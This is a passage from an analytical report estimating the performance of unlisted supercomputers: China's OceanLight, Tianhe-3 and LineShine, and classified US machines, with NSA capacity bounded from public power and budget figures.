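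Operators can also enlarge a machine after its users have described it. The Next Platform said it had hunches that OceanLight might grow to 120 or 160 cabinets, with a peak of 1.72 or 2.3 exaflop/s. Recent papers show no such growth. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025) describes 102,400 nodes with the same chip. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give 107,520 nodes and a peak of 1.5 exaflop/s in *Unfolding an Atomistic World*, the same size as in 2021. However, they ran on only 16,384 of those nodes and may have taken the total from older papers, so their figure is weaker evidence against growth than it seems.

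### Kahaner's figures and their origin

The most widely repeated estimates come from David Kahaner, founder of the Asian Technology Information Program. In a talk at SC in November 2021, he put OceanLight at about 1.3 exaflop/s peak and 1.05 on HPL, and Tianhe-3 at 1.7 peak and 1.3 on HPL, according to Data Center Dynamics' *More details slip out about China's two secret exascale supercomputers*.

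For OceanLight, his HPL figure is 5% to 13% below the range that the papers support, which is close for two such different methods. The peaks agree less well. The Next Platform dates OceanLight's HPL run to March 2021, when part of the machine may not yet have been installed. Alternatively, its operators may have run the chips below full speed. A peak of 1.3 exaflop/s corresponds to about 93,000 chips at full speed, or to all 107,520 at slightly under 2 GHz. No direct evidence supports either explanation.

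Kahaner's numbers for OceanLight match those The Next Platform published a few weeks earlier, and both sets may have come from the same people. The Next Platform says it first heard of the result off the record in April 2021, from a contact at a Chinese facility, and then spent months confirming it. HPCwire said several sources corroborated the core of Kahaner's account, but it isn't clear that these sources were independent of his.

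Later articles repeat these claims. FOSSlife's *Fugaku Retains Official #1 Spot on TOP500* and Tom's Hardware summarise Kahaner's talk, and The Next Platform's *At Long Last, HPC Officially Breaks The Exascale Barrier* repeats the two OceanLight figures in 2022 "according to rumor". All these versions trace back to unnamed people who knew of an HPL run. Dongarra has also vouched for the missing machines, but he cited the research papers as proof, so his support is not a separate measurement.

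The research papers are independent of the expert accounts but not of one another, since many teams describe the hardware in nearly the same words. But a working run is hard to copy, and several teams have reported runs on about 40 million cores. OceanLight's existence and its peak of about 1.5 exaflop/s are therefore well established. Its HPL speed is less certain because all the direct evidence for it is second-hand.

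Kahaner also told the conference that China was already running several machines of 100 to 500 petaflop/s. China's Top 100 list later supported this by including an anonymous machine from 2021 at 125 petaflop/s and another from 2022 at 208 petaflop/s.

Data Center Dynamics also cites an HPCwire report that two Chinese systems of about 260 and 315 petaflop/s were provisionally on the TOP500 in 2019 but disappeared before the list was published. Either would have ranked first. If the report is right, China was withholding flagship systems two years before OceanLight.

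### Tianhe-3

Papers provide less evidence about Tianhe-3. It uses the National University of Defense Technology's MT-3000 processor, which combines 16 general-purpose cores, 96 control cores and 1,536 accelerator cores on one chip. Kahaner had described a Phytium processor with a separate Matrix 2000+ accelerator, so he was either wrong about the hardware or describing an earlier design.

The chip's designers published a speed of 11.6 teraflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic and built a prototype with 1,024 nodes. In February 2024 The Next Platform argued that 11.6 was the chip's HPL speed and that its true peak was 12.87 teraflop/s. The prototype's peak of 11.88 petaflop/s contradicts this, because dividing it by 1,024 gives 11.6 teraflop/s per chip. *Bandwidth-Aware LLM Inference on Heterogeneous Many-Core Supercomputers* (2026) also gives the prototype's peak as 12 petaflop/s.

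The number of chips in the full machine is harder to establish. Han and colleagues write that Tianhe-3 has more than 110,000 nodes with one MT-3000 each, that the chip reaches up to 11.5 teraflop/s, and that the machine's peak is 1.6 exaflop/s. But 110,000 chips at 11.5 teraflop/s would give only 1.27 exaflop/s, and reaching 1.6 would take about 139,000 chips. Either "more than 110,000" is a very loose minimum or the figures come from different stages of construction.

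Han and colleagues ran their program on only 8,192 Tianhe-3 nodes, which have a combined peak of about 94 petaflop/s. Estimates of the full machine's size therefore rely on their description of it, whereas two teams have reported runs on more than 107,000 OceanLight nodes. Han's team may be well informed, however, because one co-author, Liang Yuan of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, appears to be the person who presented China's Top 100 list in November 2026.

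HPL efficiency falls as a machine grows, because the chips spend more time waiting for one another. The Next Platform reports 90% for a single MT-3000, 82% for the prototype and a projected 75% for a system of 100 cabinets. If Tianhe-3's efficiency is between 75% and 82%, its Rmax is between 0.95 and 1.31 exaflop/s. Tianhe-2A reached only 61%, so even 75% may be too high.

Kahaner's 1.3 exaflop/s is at the top of that range. He said he had learned of the figure only two days before his talk and that it came from the machine's first HPL run. The Next Platform's October report had put Tianhe-3 at about the same speed as OceanLight. Data Center Dynamics attributes the increase to the machine's completion at the end of October.

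The Next Platform later gave higher figures for Tianhe-3 in its February 2024 article, a rumoured 2.05 exaflop/s peak and 1.57 on HPL. Both are 21% above Kahaner's figures, so someone may have scaled his up. The new HPL figure for OceanLight, 1.22 exaflop/s, is also what results from applying the efficiency in Kahaner's figures to the published peak of 1.51. The Next Platform also wrote that Tianhe-3 would need 160,000 chips, but it calculated that count from the rumoured peak, so the count can't be used to confirm the peak. With the correct chip speed, 160,000 chips would provide only 1.86 exaflop/s.

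| Machine | Estimate | Rpeak (exaflop/s) | Rmax (exaflop/s) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OceanLight | From papers | 1.49–1.53 | 1.10–1.20 | Large runs, published chip speed, efficiency of two related machines |
| OceanLight | Kahaner, 2021 | 1.3 | 1.05 | Unnamed sources |
| OceanLight | The Next Platform, 2024 | 1.5 | 1.22 | Published peak, efficiency apparently from the 2021 figures |
| Tianhe-3 | From papers | 1.27–1.6 | 0.95–1.31 | Users' description, prototype's efficiency |
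| Tianhe-3 | Kahaner, 2021 | 1.7 | 1.3 | Unnamed sources |
| Tianhe-3 | The Next Platform, 2024 | 2.05 | 1.57 | Rumour |

Writers disagree about where Tianhe-3 is. FOSSlife places it in Tianjin, and Tom's Hardware in Guangzhou. The confusion grew in December 2023, when the Guangzhou centre unveiled a machine named Tianhe Xingyi. Tom's Hardware's *China uses mysterious homegrown chips for new Tianhe Xingyi supercomputer* reported a promise of doubled performance but found no specifications. The Next Platform and the reference page *Tianhe-3* treat Xingyi as Tianhe-3, but several Next Platform readers objected that Xingyi was a separate and much smaller machine.

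The readers may well be right. Doubling Tianhe-2A would give about 200 petaflop/s, which is far too slow for Tianhe-3, and The Next Platform had to assume a mistranslation to explain the mismatch. If there are two machines, estimates that treat them as one leave a machine out. The *Tianhe-3* page adds that the Guangzhou centre upgraded Xingyi in 2025, but that no technical details are public.

### The reported third machine

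Kahaner also spoke of a third exascale system, a two-exaflop/s machine that the computer maker Sugon was to build for the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen by 2022. The evidence shows only a plan and a prototype. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China has more supercomputer power than any other country* reports that Chinese state media announced three exascale prototypes in 2018, including Sugon's. Articles that count three Chinese exascale machines sometimes treat these prototypes as finished systems.

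Sugon planned to use processors from Hygon, which made them under licence from the American company AMD. TOP500's *China Reveals Third Exascale Prototype* warned that the US government could block the design by cutting off the licence. In 2019 the United States put AMD's Chinese partner on the Entity List. Depei Qian of Beihang University said in 2021 that Sugon would switch to a new version of the processor and to Hygon's own accelerator, but Kahaner doubted Sugon could do so soon.

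Hygon's chips power a large machine called ORISE. Han and colleagues used all 7,086 of its nodes, each of which pairs a Hygon processor with four Hygon accelerators. ORISE has a peak of 200 petaflop/s, a tenth of what Sugon had planned for Shenzhen. In April 2026, Han and colleagues called it China's most advanced supercomputer of the GPU type, which suggests that no Hygon machine ten times as fast was running elsewhere in the country.

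The Shenzhen centre eventually got a two-exaflop/s machine, LineShine. It uses a different Chinese processor, and its hardware development began in 2023, according to Dongarra. LineShine probably took the place of the Sugon machine, so a tally that includes both would count one project twice.

### A possible match on China's 2026 list

The two anonymous exascale machines on China's 2026 Top 100 list scored 1.322 and 1.195 exaflop/s on HPL, close to the estimates for Tianhe-3 and OceanLight. The first score is within 2% of Kahaner's figure for Tianhe-3. The second is at the upper end of the papers' range for OceanLight and implies an efficiency of 78% to 80%, about the same as that of the anonymous Sunway machine on the 2023 list.

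The fit for Tianhe-3 is weaker if its peak is 1.6 exaflop/s, because its efficiency would then be 83%, slightly higher than that of its small prototype. With Kahaner's peak of 1.7 exaflop/s, the efficiency would be 78%. The estimates also cover a wide enough range that two new machines of about the same size could match them by chance.

If these are the same two machines, the rumoured 1.57 exaflop/s for Tianhe-3 is about 19% too high. Adding OceanLight and Tianhe-3 to the Chinese list's total would also count about 2.5 exaflop/s twice.

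## LineShine: estimates before its listing compared with its measured results

Nobody has published an HPL result under the name OceanLight or Tianhe-3, so the estimates of their speed remain unchecked. LineShine makes it possible to check the method used for those estimates. Scientists published papers about runs on it in the first half of 2026, journalists wrote about it in April and May, and it entered the TOP500 with a measured speed on June 23.

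Multiplying the node count in the papers by the chip's published speed gives a theoretical peak of 2.47 exaflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic. The listed peak is 2.736 exaflop/s, so the estimate was about 10% too low. Some press reports based on the same research had much larger errors.

### From the first traces to the listing

Dongarra dates the start of LineShine's development to 2023. TOP500 lists its installation year as 2025 but gives no month, so the machine went unlisted for between 6 and 18 months. If its builders finished in spring 2025, LineShine missed two lists, but if they finished in December, the next list was the one it entered. OceanLight, by comparison, has been absent for more than five years. LineShine's operator may have spent the unlisted months getting the new machine to work.

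Public traces of LineShine go back at least to January 2026. Rao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Matrix-PIC*, described a plasma simulation on an "LS pilot system", whose nodes each held two of LineShine's LX2 processors. They gave the chip more than 256 cores, a clock rate of at least 1.3 GHz and matrix units that work on blocks of 8 by 8 numbers. If each core completes one block per cycle, it performs 64 multiplications and 64 additions, or 128 operations. The chip's peak in 64-bit arithmetic is then at least

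$$256 \times 128 \times 1.3\ \text{GHz} \approx 42.6\ \text{teraflop/s}.$$

The true figure is 60.3 teraflop/s, so the lower bound was correct but 29% too low. A pilot system also doesn't indicate how large the later machine will be.

The Shenzhen centre unveiled the full machine at a conference in April. TechRadar's *Forget GPUs* called it Lingsheng, a transliteration of the Chinese name, and reported a target of two exaflop/s with 47,000 processors in 92 cabinets. The TOP500 entry lists the machine as LingKun, which TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives as the name of its hardware platform. Anyone compiling a tally from public reports had to recognise that LineShine, Lingsheng, LingKun and "LS" were the same project.

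Papers about runs on the whole machine appeared within weeks. In April, *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported training an AI model of the forces between atoms on 12.4 million ARM processor cores. The run reached 1.2 exaflop/s in 32-bit arithmetic, which the paper gave as 24.41% of the theoretical peak. These figures imply a 32-bit peak of 4.92 exaflop/s. The LX2 is half as fast at 64 bits, so the 64-bit peak was about 2.46 exaflop/s. An outsider could therefore have estimated LineShine's peak two months before the listing, without knowing the number of nodes.

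On May 9, *Transforming the Use of Earth Observation Data* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gave the node count and the chip's speed. The paper describes using 20,480 nodes, each with two LX2 chips, to train a model that compresses satellite images. Each chip has 304 cores and a 64-bit peak of 60.3 teraflop/s, so each node has 608 cores and a peak of 120.6 teraflop/s. The combined peak of the 20,480 nodes is therefore 2.47 exaflop/s.

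### Where "1.54 exaflops" came from

The most misleading number about LineShine, 1.54 exaflop/s, also comes from the paper on satellite images. Tom's Hardware's *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54-exaflops 'LineShine' supercomputer* described LineShine as a 1.54-exaflop/s-class machine. TechNode wrote on May 18 that the system delivers up to 1.54 exaflop/s.

The 1.54 exaflop/s that Zhang and colleagues reported is the speed they sustained while training a model with about six billion parameters in BFloat16, a 16-bit number format. They ran 20 training steps, timed the last ten and divided the calculated number of operations by the average time. The 20,480 nodes have a 16-bit peak of 9.83 exaflop/s, so the training run reached 15.7% of it. Treating 1.54 exaflop/s as the machine's 16-bit capacity therefore underestimates that capacity by a factor of more than six.

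The same number would have been only 30% too low as an estimate of LineShine's HPL score, which may be why it looked plausible. The paper also gives a "peak" of 2.16 exaflop/s, which is even easier to mistake for an HPL score because it is within 2% of the eventual result. The match is a coincidence, since the 2.16 is also a 16-bit training speed, calculated without the time spent on communication and reading data.

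The reported core counts were also wrong. Tom's Hardware gave 2,451,840 and TechNode "more than 2.45 million", but both also printed the correct number of chips (40,960) and cores per chip (304), which give a total of 12,451,840. Someone seems to have dropped the first digit. TechNode credited the Chinese outlet Jiwei for its report. Since both totals are missing the same digit, the two outlets are most likely repeating one error, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

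Tom's Hardware correctly calculated the 64-bit peak as 2.47 exaflop/s later in the same article. A dataset compiled only from headlines would therefore contain the wrong figure.

TechRadar's coverage of the April announcement described a production system of 1,580 servers with x86 processors, the family that Intel and AMD make, and a peak above 10 petaflop/s. That peak is about half a percent of the two exaflop/s given in the same article, so the servers must belong to another system or to a small part of this one. TechRadar also doubted the project because no Chinese x86 chip could compete with Intel's or AMD's. The LX2 is an ARM chip, so the objection didn't apply.

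In *China builds exascale supercomputer without GPUs*, Peddie wrote in May that LineShine had 47,000 processors, but also that it had 20,480 nodes with two processors each, which makes 40,960. The 15% gap between the two counts was the best available clue that the papers and the announcement described different amounts of hardware.

### The estimates against the listing

The TOP500 entry lists 13,789,440 cores, which is exactly 22,680 nodes at 608 cores per node. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on simulating the human brain, gave the same node count in September. Multiplying the cores by 128 operations per cycle and the listed clock rate of 1.55 GHz gives 2,735.82 petaflop/s, which matches the listed peak to the last digit.

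| Figure before the listing | Origin | Listed value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 nodes | Zhang and colleagues | 22,680 | −9.7% |
| 47,000 chips | April announcement | 45,360 | +3.6% |
| 2.45 million cores | Tom's Hardware, TechNode | 13.79 million | −82% |
| 2.47 exaflop/s peak (64-bit) | 20,480 nodes × 120.6 teraflop/s | 2.736 | −9.7% |
| 2.83 exaflop/s peak (64-bit) | 47,000 chips × 60.3 teraflop/s | 2.736 | +3.6% |
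| 2 exaflop/s target | April announcement | 2.198 on HPL | −9.0% |
| 1.54 exaflop/s (16-bit training) | Tom's Hardware, TechNode | 2.198 on HPL | −30%, though the quantities differ |

The chip's published speed was right, so almost all the error in the two peak estimates comes from the number of chips. The papers gave too few chips and the announcement slightly too many, so the listed peak lies between the two estimates.

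The papers' figure is low, even though Zhang and colleagues described their run as "full-scale" and *Extreme-Scale Atomistic Simulation of Real-Temperature Magnetic Skyrmion Dynamics by Coupled Spin-Lattice Modeling* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) called 20,480 nodes the "full-scale machine". The cabinet layout may explain this. Dongarra's report puts 256 nodes in a cabinet, so 20,480 nodes fill exactly 80 cabinets, and the 18,432 nodes that Feng and colleagues used for their largest run fill exactly 72. Scientists like to divide a simulation into equal blocks, so 80 full cabinets probably suited them better than 22,680 nodes.

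The machine may instead have grown between April and June, but the April announcement had already mentioned 92 cabinets. Published descriptions remained vague after the listing. In September, *Extreme-Scale Linear-Scaling Kohn-Sham DFT at 100 Million Atoms* (2026) still described a machine with "over 20,000" nodes and a 64-bit peak of more than 2.5 exaflop/s.

The cabinet count, by contrast, gives an estimate above the listed figure. Ninety-two full cabinets would hold 23,552 nodes, or 47,104 chips, which is presumably the source of the round 47,000. Their 64-bit peak would be 2.84 exaflop/s, 4% above the listed peak. The 872 additional nodes could be spares or nodes that run system services, or the last cabinets could be partly empty. If those nodes exist, the HPL run left out nearly 4% of the hardware, and the higher estimate better describes the machine installed in Shenzhen. We can't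 tell from the listing whether they exist, because an operator chooses which nodes to include in a run.

If OceanLight's largest published run left out the same share of the machine as LineShine's did, OceanLight's 64-bit peak would be about 1.7 exaflop/s rather than 1.53. One machine is not enough to establish a correction factor, but LineShine shows that a "full-system" run can leave out a tenth of the system.

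### Forecasting the HPL score

An outsider who wanted LineShine's Rmax also had to guess its efficiency. Fugaku was the most natural comparison because it also consists entirely of ARM processors with fast memory in the same package. It reached 82%. TaihuLight, which also lacks separate accelerators, reached 74%. Combining these two efficiencies with the two chip counts gives four forecasts:

| 64-bit peak used | At TaihuLight's 74% | At Fugaku's 82% |
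|---|---|---|
| 2.47 exaflop/s (papers) | 1.83 (17% too low) | 2.03 (8% too low) |
| 2.83 exaflop/s (announcement) | 2.10 (4% too low) | 2.33 (6% too high) |

Three of the four forecasts are within 8% of the measured 2.198 exaflop/s, but their comparison machines were chosen after the result was known. Combining the papers' node count with the efficiency of Aurora, which reached only 51% of its peak, would have given a forecast of 1.26 exaflop/s, 43% too low. For a new kind of machine, the assumed efficiency can easily cause more error than the chip count.

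Before the listing, journalists were suspicious of the two-exaflop/s target. TechRadar assumed it was a theoretical peak and concluded that LineShine could not beat El Capitan on that measure. Peddie asked for independent validation and warned that theoretical peaks often far exceed sustained speeds. But 47,000 chips at 60.3 teraflop/s each have a combined peak of 2.83 exaflop/s, so two exaflop/s was more likely a cautious target for measured speed. In June, Jon Peddie Research described the machine's speed as confirmed.

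None of these spring press reports gave a power figure, so LineShine cannot be used to test power estimates. The later figures are consistent with one another. Dongarra gives 690 watts per chip, or 31.3 megawatts for 45,360 chips. That is 74% of the 42.2 megawatts in the TOP500 entry, and external memory, the network and other equipment would account for the rest.

### Dongarra's report and what remains secret

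Dongarra's report is the most complete single description of LineShine's hardware. It is dated June 23, the day of the listing, so it isn't an advance estimate. It also needs checking, because several of its numbers are inconsistent.

It gives the node count as "22,000+" in one place and 22,680 in another, but its packaging figures of 256 nodes per cabinet and more than 90 cabinets imply at least 23,040. Its total of 13,698,720 cores works out to 604 per node, although the same table gives 608. The TOP500 entry confirms 22,680 nodes with 608 cores each.

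The memory figures differ by a factor of two. One passage gives each chip 32 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in the chip's own package, and 256 gigabytes of ordinary memory. Another gives each chip 64 and roughly 500 gigabytes, but these are almost certainly the totals for a node with two chips. The HPL problem took up 11.3 petabytes. With the smaller figures, the machine has 13 to 14 petabytes of memory, depending on how one defines a gigabyte, and the problem fills 81% to 87% of it, close to the 80% that TOP500 recommends. With the larger figures, the problem would fill less than half the memory, which would be strange for a record attempt.

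Neither the TOP500 entry nor the report names the LX2's manufacturer or the process used to make it. Peddie attributes the chip to Huawei. Tom's Hardware called it "Huawei-designed" in a headline, but the article said that the centre does not disclose the developer and that a joint design or a separate state-backed designer was also possible. The pilot phase reportedly used 100 servers with Huawei's existing Kunpeng processors, which shows that the centre bought from Huawei but not who designed the LX2. China Electronics News (2026) described the LX2 as self-developed and its HBM as the first made in China, but these descriptions don't identify the suppliers either.

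The manufacturing process can't be inferred from performance figures either. A commenter on the Tom's Hardware article assumed that each core completed 64 operations per cycle, inferred a clock rate of 3.1 GHz and thought this plausible for a 5-nanometre process. The cores actually complete 128 operations per cycle at 1.55 GHz, which gives the same speed per chip. Without knowing which factory made LineShine's 45,360 chips and what share of that factory's chips were usable, forecasters can't say how many more China could make.

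### A test with a cooperative operator

LineShine was an easy case because its operator wanted people to know about it. Lu Yutong, its chief designer and the director of the Shenzhen centre, co-wrote the papers by Rao, Zhou, Zhang, Chen and Feng and their colleagues, so the node counts and chip speeds in them came from teams with direct knowledge of the machine. Dongarra counts 14 Gordon Bell Prize-related submissions that used LineShine, six of which became finalists for the main prize or its climate counterpart. After the listing, the centre gave the result and an account of the design to the state news agency Xinhua, which published them in *China's LineShine tops supercomputer ranking with all-CPU architecture* (2026).

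The comparison suggests only that multiplying a machine's node count by its chip speed can come within about 10% of its theoretical peak when users describe the machine honestly and run on most of it. OceanLight, with its very large published runs, meets those conditions better than Tianhe-3.

The comparison can't show how well the method works when sources are deceptive, because the papers and the HPL submission both came from people working with the same operator, and a false chip count could have appeared in both. It also doesn't show how many machines the method misses, because even an estimate that is 10% off requires somebody to have mentioned the machine. At the end of 2025, LineShine was already installed, but a count based on research papers would probably have left it out.

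The paper by Zhou and colleagues reports results from another such machine. They ran their program on two exascale systems, the second identified in their results table only as a GPU system with about 45,000 accelerators. It reached 1.048 exaflop/s in 32-bit arithmetic, 35.52% of its peak, so its 32-bit peak is 2.95 exaflop/s. Every institution named in the paper is Chinese. If the machine is also in China, the 200-petaflop/s ORISE was not the country's most advanced GPU supercomputer in April 2026, contrary to Han and colleagues' description. If its accelerators are half as fast in 64-bit arithmetic, its 64-bit peak is about 1.5 exaflop/s. That would make it another candidate for one of the two anonymous exascale machines on China's 2026 list and would weaken the case for matching them with OceanLight and Tianhe-3.

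## Classified machines: evidence from budgets, contracts and official statements

Governments disclose much less about the computers they use for secret work than LineShine's designers did about theirs, but not all of these computers are missing from the TOP500. El Capitan, ranked second, simulates American nuclear weapons at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. The government keeps that work secret but has published the computer's speed since November 2024.

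Other agencies do keep machines off the list. The best-documented case is the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes. Outsiders have to estimate the speed of its computers from construction budgets, contracts and official statements, which can at best give an upper limit.

### How a weapons laboratory lists a machine

Livermore benchmarks a new machine before connecting it to a classified network. LeGendre and Bertsch (2025), in *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary*, describe the sequence for El Capitan:

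1. The manufacturer, HPE, delivered the computing nodes between March and May 2024.
2. Administrators got access in June, and the first users followed on an unclassified network.
3. HPE ran benchmarks on site, and Livermore accepted the machine in October.
4. Livermore's scientists tested unclassified programs on it. One of them, Ares, ran four times as fast on 2,048 nodes as it had on 4,096 nodes of Sierra, an older Livermore machine.
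5. In March 2025 Livermore moved El Capitan to its classified network.

El Capitan also ran unclassified science before it moved to classified work, including a tsunami warning system that won the Gordon Bell Prize, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026). Sequoia, an earlier Livermore machine, also moved to classified work after a period of open use, as *Sequoia supercomputer transitions to classified work* reports.

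Livermore can still publish new results after such a move. El Capitan first scored 1.742 exaflop/s on HPL, using 11.04 million cores. In November 2025, eight months after the move, TOP500's *El Capitan Retains #1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe's First Exascale System* (2025) reported a higher score of 1.809 exaflop/s on 11.34 million cores. TOP500 called this "a significant remeasurement" but didn't give the date of the run. Livermore may have run HPL before the move and submitted the score later, or run it on the classified network and released the score.

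The TOP500 list doesn't indicate El Capitan's secret use. The June 2026 data from Meuer and colleagues give its field of use as "Research", the same label as for Frontier, which belongs to the Energy Department's science office. Livermore's annual report is more specific, mentioning weapon certification, fusion research, nonproliferation and counterterrorism. The vague label doesn't affect a count of national capacity, because the American total includes El Capitan's speed. But the list doesn't show how much of that total serves the military.

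### Anonymous entries on the TOP500

The TOP500 has had a "classified" category since its early years. TOP500's *National Security Agency* page shows that the agency had machines on the list under its own name from 1993 to 1998, all in that category. In 2017, WikiChip Fuse's *TOP500 50th List Anniversary* still gave "classified" as one of the list's six categories.

No single series covers the whole period, so the table combines several kinds of count. The figures for 2000 and 2001 come from articles in the trade paper Government Computer News (GCN): Daukantas's *Energy holds supercomputing high ground* (2000), Daukantas (2001), and *U.S. government has world's six fastest computers* (2000). TOP500's *Government Classified* covers an anonymous American site that appeared on lists between 2005 and 2012.

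| List | What the count covers | Machines | Highest rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | NSA, by name | 2 | 4 |
| June 1994 | NSA, by name | 6 | 9 |
| June 1998 | NSA, by name | 1 | 491 |
| June 2000 | US government machines marked classified | 22 of 75 | – |
| November 2000 | US government machines marked classified | 17 of 75 | – |
| June 2001 | US government machines marked classified | 30 of 85 | – |
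| November 2005 | Site named "Government Classified" | 3 | 81 |
| June 2012 | Site named "Government Classified" | 1 | 423 |
| June 2025 | US machines with only "Government" as their site | 5 | 170 |

The TOP500 listed fewer and fewer machines under the NSA's name in the late 1990s, but it still included large anonymous ones. On the June 1998 list, the second- and third-ranked machines belonged to an American site identified only as "Government", and their field of use was listed as "Classified". Their combined speed was 1.53 teraflop/s, more than the 1.34 teraflop/s of the top-ranked machine, ASCI Red.

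ASCI Red was at Sandia, another nuclear weapons laboratory, yet the TOP500 listed its field as "Research", so the "classified" label doesn't cover every machine that did secret work. The label seems to have been used for owners who wanted to stay anonymous.

Anonymous machines have since become a very small part of the list. In June 2025, the five American ones had a combined HPL speed of about 26 petaflop/s, 1.5% of El Capitan's score at the time. A full count is difficult because TOP500 labels these machines inconsistently. It lists the site named "Government Classified" under "Government", but lists three machines from 2006 at another unnamed American site under "Classified".

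Some anonymous entries may be out of date. eWeek's *IBM, Cray Dominate List of Top 10 Fastest Supercomputers* describes an unnamed US agency's Cray CS-Storm, which was in the top ten in November 2014. Two of the five anonymous machines on the June 2025 list have the same generation of Intel processor and the same Nvidia accelerator as the CS-Storm, so one of them is almost certainly that computer. Supercomputers don't usually stay in service for more than ten years, and a secretive agency has little reason to tell TOP500 that it has shut one down.

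The TOP500's anonymous government entries apparently include a non-American machine. TOP500's *DAIDC* describes a 6.18-petaflop/s system with Nvidia A100 chips, installed in 2023 at a site named only as "Government". It ranked 209th in June 2025 but was not among that list's American machines.

### Weapons laboratories outside the United States

None of the 20 fastest machines on the June 2026 list has a British, French, Russian or Chinese weapons laboratory as its named site. This is weak evidence about what those laboratories own, because they could have slower machines on the list, share a computer with civilian researchers, or use unlisted machines.

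Britain and France have listed such machines in the past. Tera-100, at the military branch of France's atomic energy commission, ranked sixth in November 2010. Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment has entered machines under its own name.

A Chinese military university developed Tianhe-2A, but neither that fact nor the anonymous entries on China's own Top 100 list show which computers China's weapons designers use. Any estimate of a Russian or Chinese weapons laboratory's computing capacity would be a guess unless it started from a named machine, a purchase or a known power supply.

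### The NSA's computing centre at Fort Meade

The NSA kept building computing facilities after its name disappeared from the TOP500. In May 2013 it broke ground on High Performance Computing Center-2 at Fort Meade, Maryland, according to NSA's *Groundbreaking Ceremony Held for Computing Center* (2013).

The most useful evidence about the centre is a budget request to Congress, the Department of Defense's *Military Construction Defense Wide* (2013). It gives a "technical load" of 60 megawatts, meaning the electricity available to the equipment on the computer floors. The project's total cost was $792.2 million. Of this, $230 million was for electrical systems, two and a half times the cost of the data hall.

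That money paid for a building rather than for supercomputers. The request lists another $40 million, from other budgets, for equipment, furniture, information technology and security fittings. El Capitan cost $600 million to build, according to Live Science's *World's fastest supercomputer 'El Capitan' goes online*. That is about $20 million per megawatt, so $40 million would buy about two megawatts of computers for a 60-megawatt building. The NSA must therefore pay for most of its computers from budget lines outside the construction request.

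The builders' documents are consistent with a large centre but don't show what it contains. AFCEA's *Fort Meade to Build New High-performance Computing Center* reports a $564.7 million design and construction contract. *High Performance Computer Center (HPCC) 2*, from Kiewit, one of the builders, describes a building of about 570,000 square feet, designed with the technical load split among several data halls. The centre could therefore hold many separate computers.

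The planned completion date was January 2015 in the budget request, September 2015 in the contract and 2016 in the NSA's announcement. All these documents predate the centre's opening, so they show how much power the NSA planned for but not how much equipment it later installed. Finding that out would require a site visit or a leak.

Public budgets can also conceal whole sites. NSA's *Overseas Contingency Operations Military Construction, Defense-Wide* (2010) requests $41.9 million for a "Classified Project" at a "Classified Location". Outsiders can't tell whether the money was for computers, offices or a listening post.

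Even a large request for a named site may contain no information about computing. NSA's *FY 2026 Military Construction, Defense-Wide* (2025) asks for $981.6 million: $500 million for a cryptologic centre in Texas, $455 million for the fifth in a series of replacement buildings at Fort Meade, and the rest for widening a road. The 2013 request described the first of these buildings as staff workspace with a car park. Converting the whole $981.6 million into computing speed would therefore be a mistake.

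### From megawatts to a range of speeds

A known power supply limits how fast the computers in a building can be. El Capitan performs 60.94 billion operations per second for each watt on HPL, according to TOP500's *June 2026* (2026). If the NSA filled its centre with machines of the same design, their combined HPL speed would be

$$60\times10^{6}\ \text{W}\times 60.94\times10^{9}\ \frac{\text{operations per second}}{\text{W}}\approx 3.66\times10^{18}\ \text{operations per second},$$

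or 3.66 exaflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic. This is about twice El Capitan's score, because the centre has about twice the power.

The result depends heavily on the age of the hardware. The next table shows the same calculation using the efficiencies of other machines, including KAIROS, a small French system that led the efficiency ranking in November 2025.

| Machine used for comparison | Year | Gigaflop/s per watt | HPL speed at 60 megawatts |
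|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous US government machine (probably the Cray CS-Storm) | 2014 | 2.4 | 0.14 exaflop/s |
| Sierra | 2018 | 12.7 | 0.76 exaflop/s |
| El Capitan | 2024 | 60.94 | 3.66 exaflop/s |
| KAIROS | 2025 | 73.28 | 4.40 exaflop/s |

When the centre was due to open, 60 megawatts would have supported at most a few hundred petaflop/s. The same building could now support more than 20 times as much as with 2014 hardware, without any new construction that would show up in satellite images. Anyone estimating computing capacity from power therefore has to state which generation of chips they assume.

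For a given generation, the result is a ceiling. Several things keep real machines below it:

- **Other equipment.** Storage, networks and ordinary servers use part of the technical load. An agency that collects large amounts of data presumably needs a lot of storage.
- **Older machines.** Agencies replace their computers in stages, so less efficient models share the power supply with new ones.
- **Spare capacity.** Engineers design for the highest load they expect, and a data hall may stand partly empty for years.
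- **Cooling.** The 60 megawatts already exclude the main cooling plant, which the request lists under mechanical systems. But outsiders often know only a site's total power supply, and then they have to subtract cooling first. If 60 megawatts were the total and cooling and other overheads took a quarter, the ceiling would fall to 2.74 exaflop/s.

The NSA doesn't publish how it divides its technical load, so the shares in this example are invented for illustration. Storage, networks and ordinary servers take 30% of the load, and the remaining 42 megawatts are split equally between machines as efficient as El Capitan and machines as efficient as Sierra. The more efficient half supplies 1.28 exaflop/s and the other half 0.27. The total of 1.55 exaflop/s is only 42% of the ceiling, even though the example assumes no empty halls.

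The ceiling would be too low if the NSA had expanded the power supply since 2013 or bought chips more efficient than El Capitan's. It also covers only one site, so it doesn't show that American intelligence agencies have at most 3.66 exaflop/s in total.

For AI, the calculation must also be done in H100-equivalents. El Capitan's core count corresponds to 45,000 AMD MI300A chips. AMD rates each at about 981 teraflop/s in 16-bit arithmetic, almost the same as an H100, so the machine equals about 45,000 H100s. At the same efficiency, 60 megawatts would support about 90,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.6% of Epoch AI's estimate of the world total. Analysts use the same method to estimate the computing capacity of company data centres, many of which have much larger power supplies.

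### From a budget to a range of speeds

Spending gives a looser estimate of computing capacity than power does. Based on El Capitan's HPL score and $600 million price, a billion dollars spent on similar machines would buy about 3 exaflop/s.

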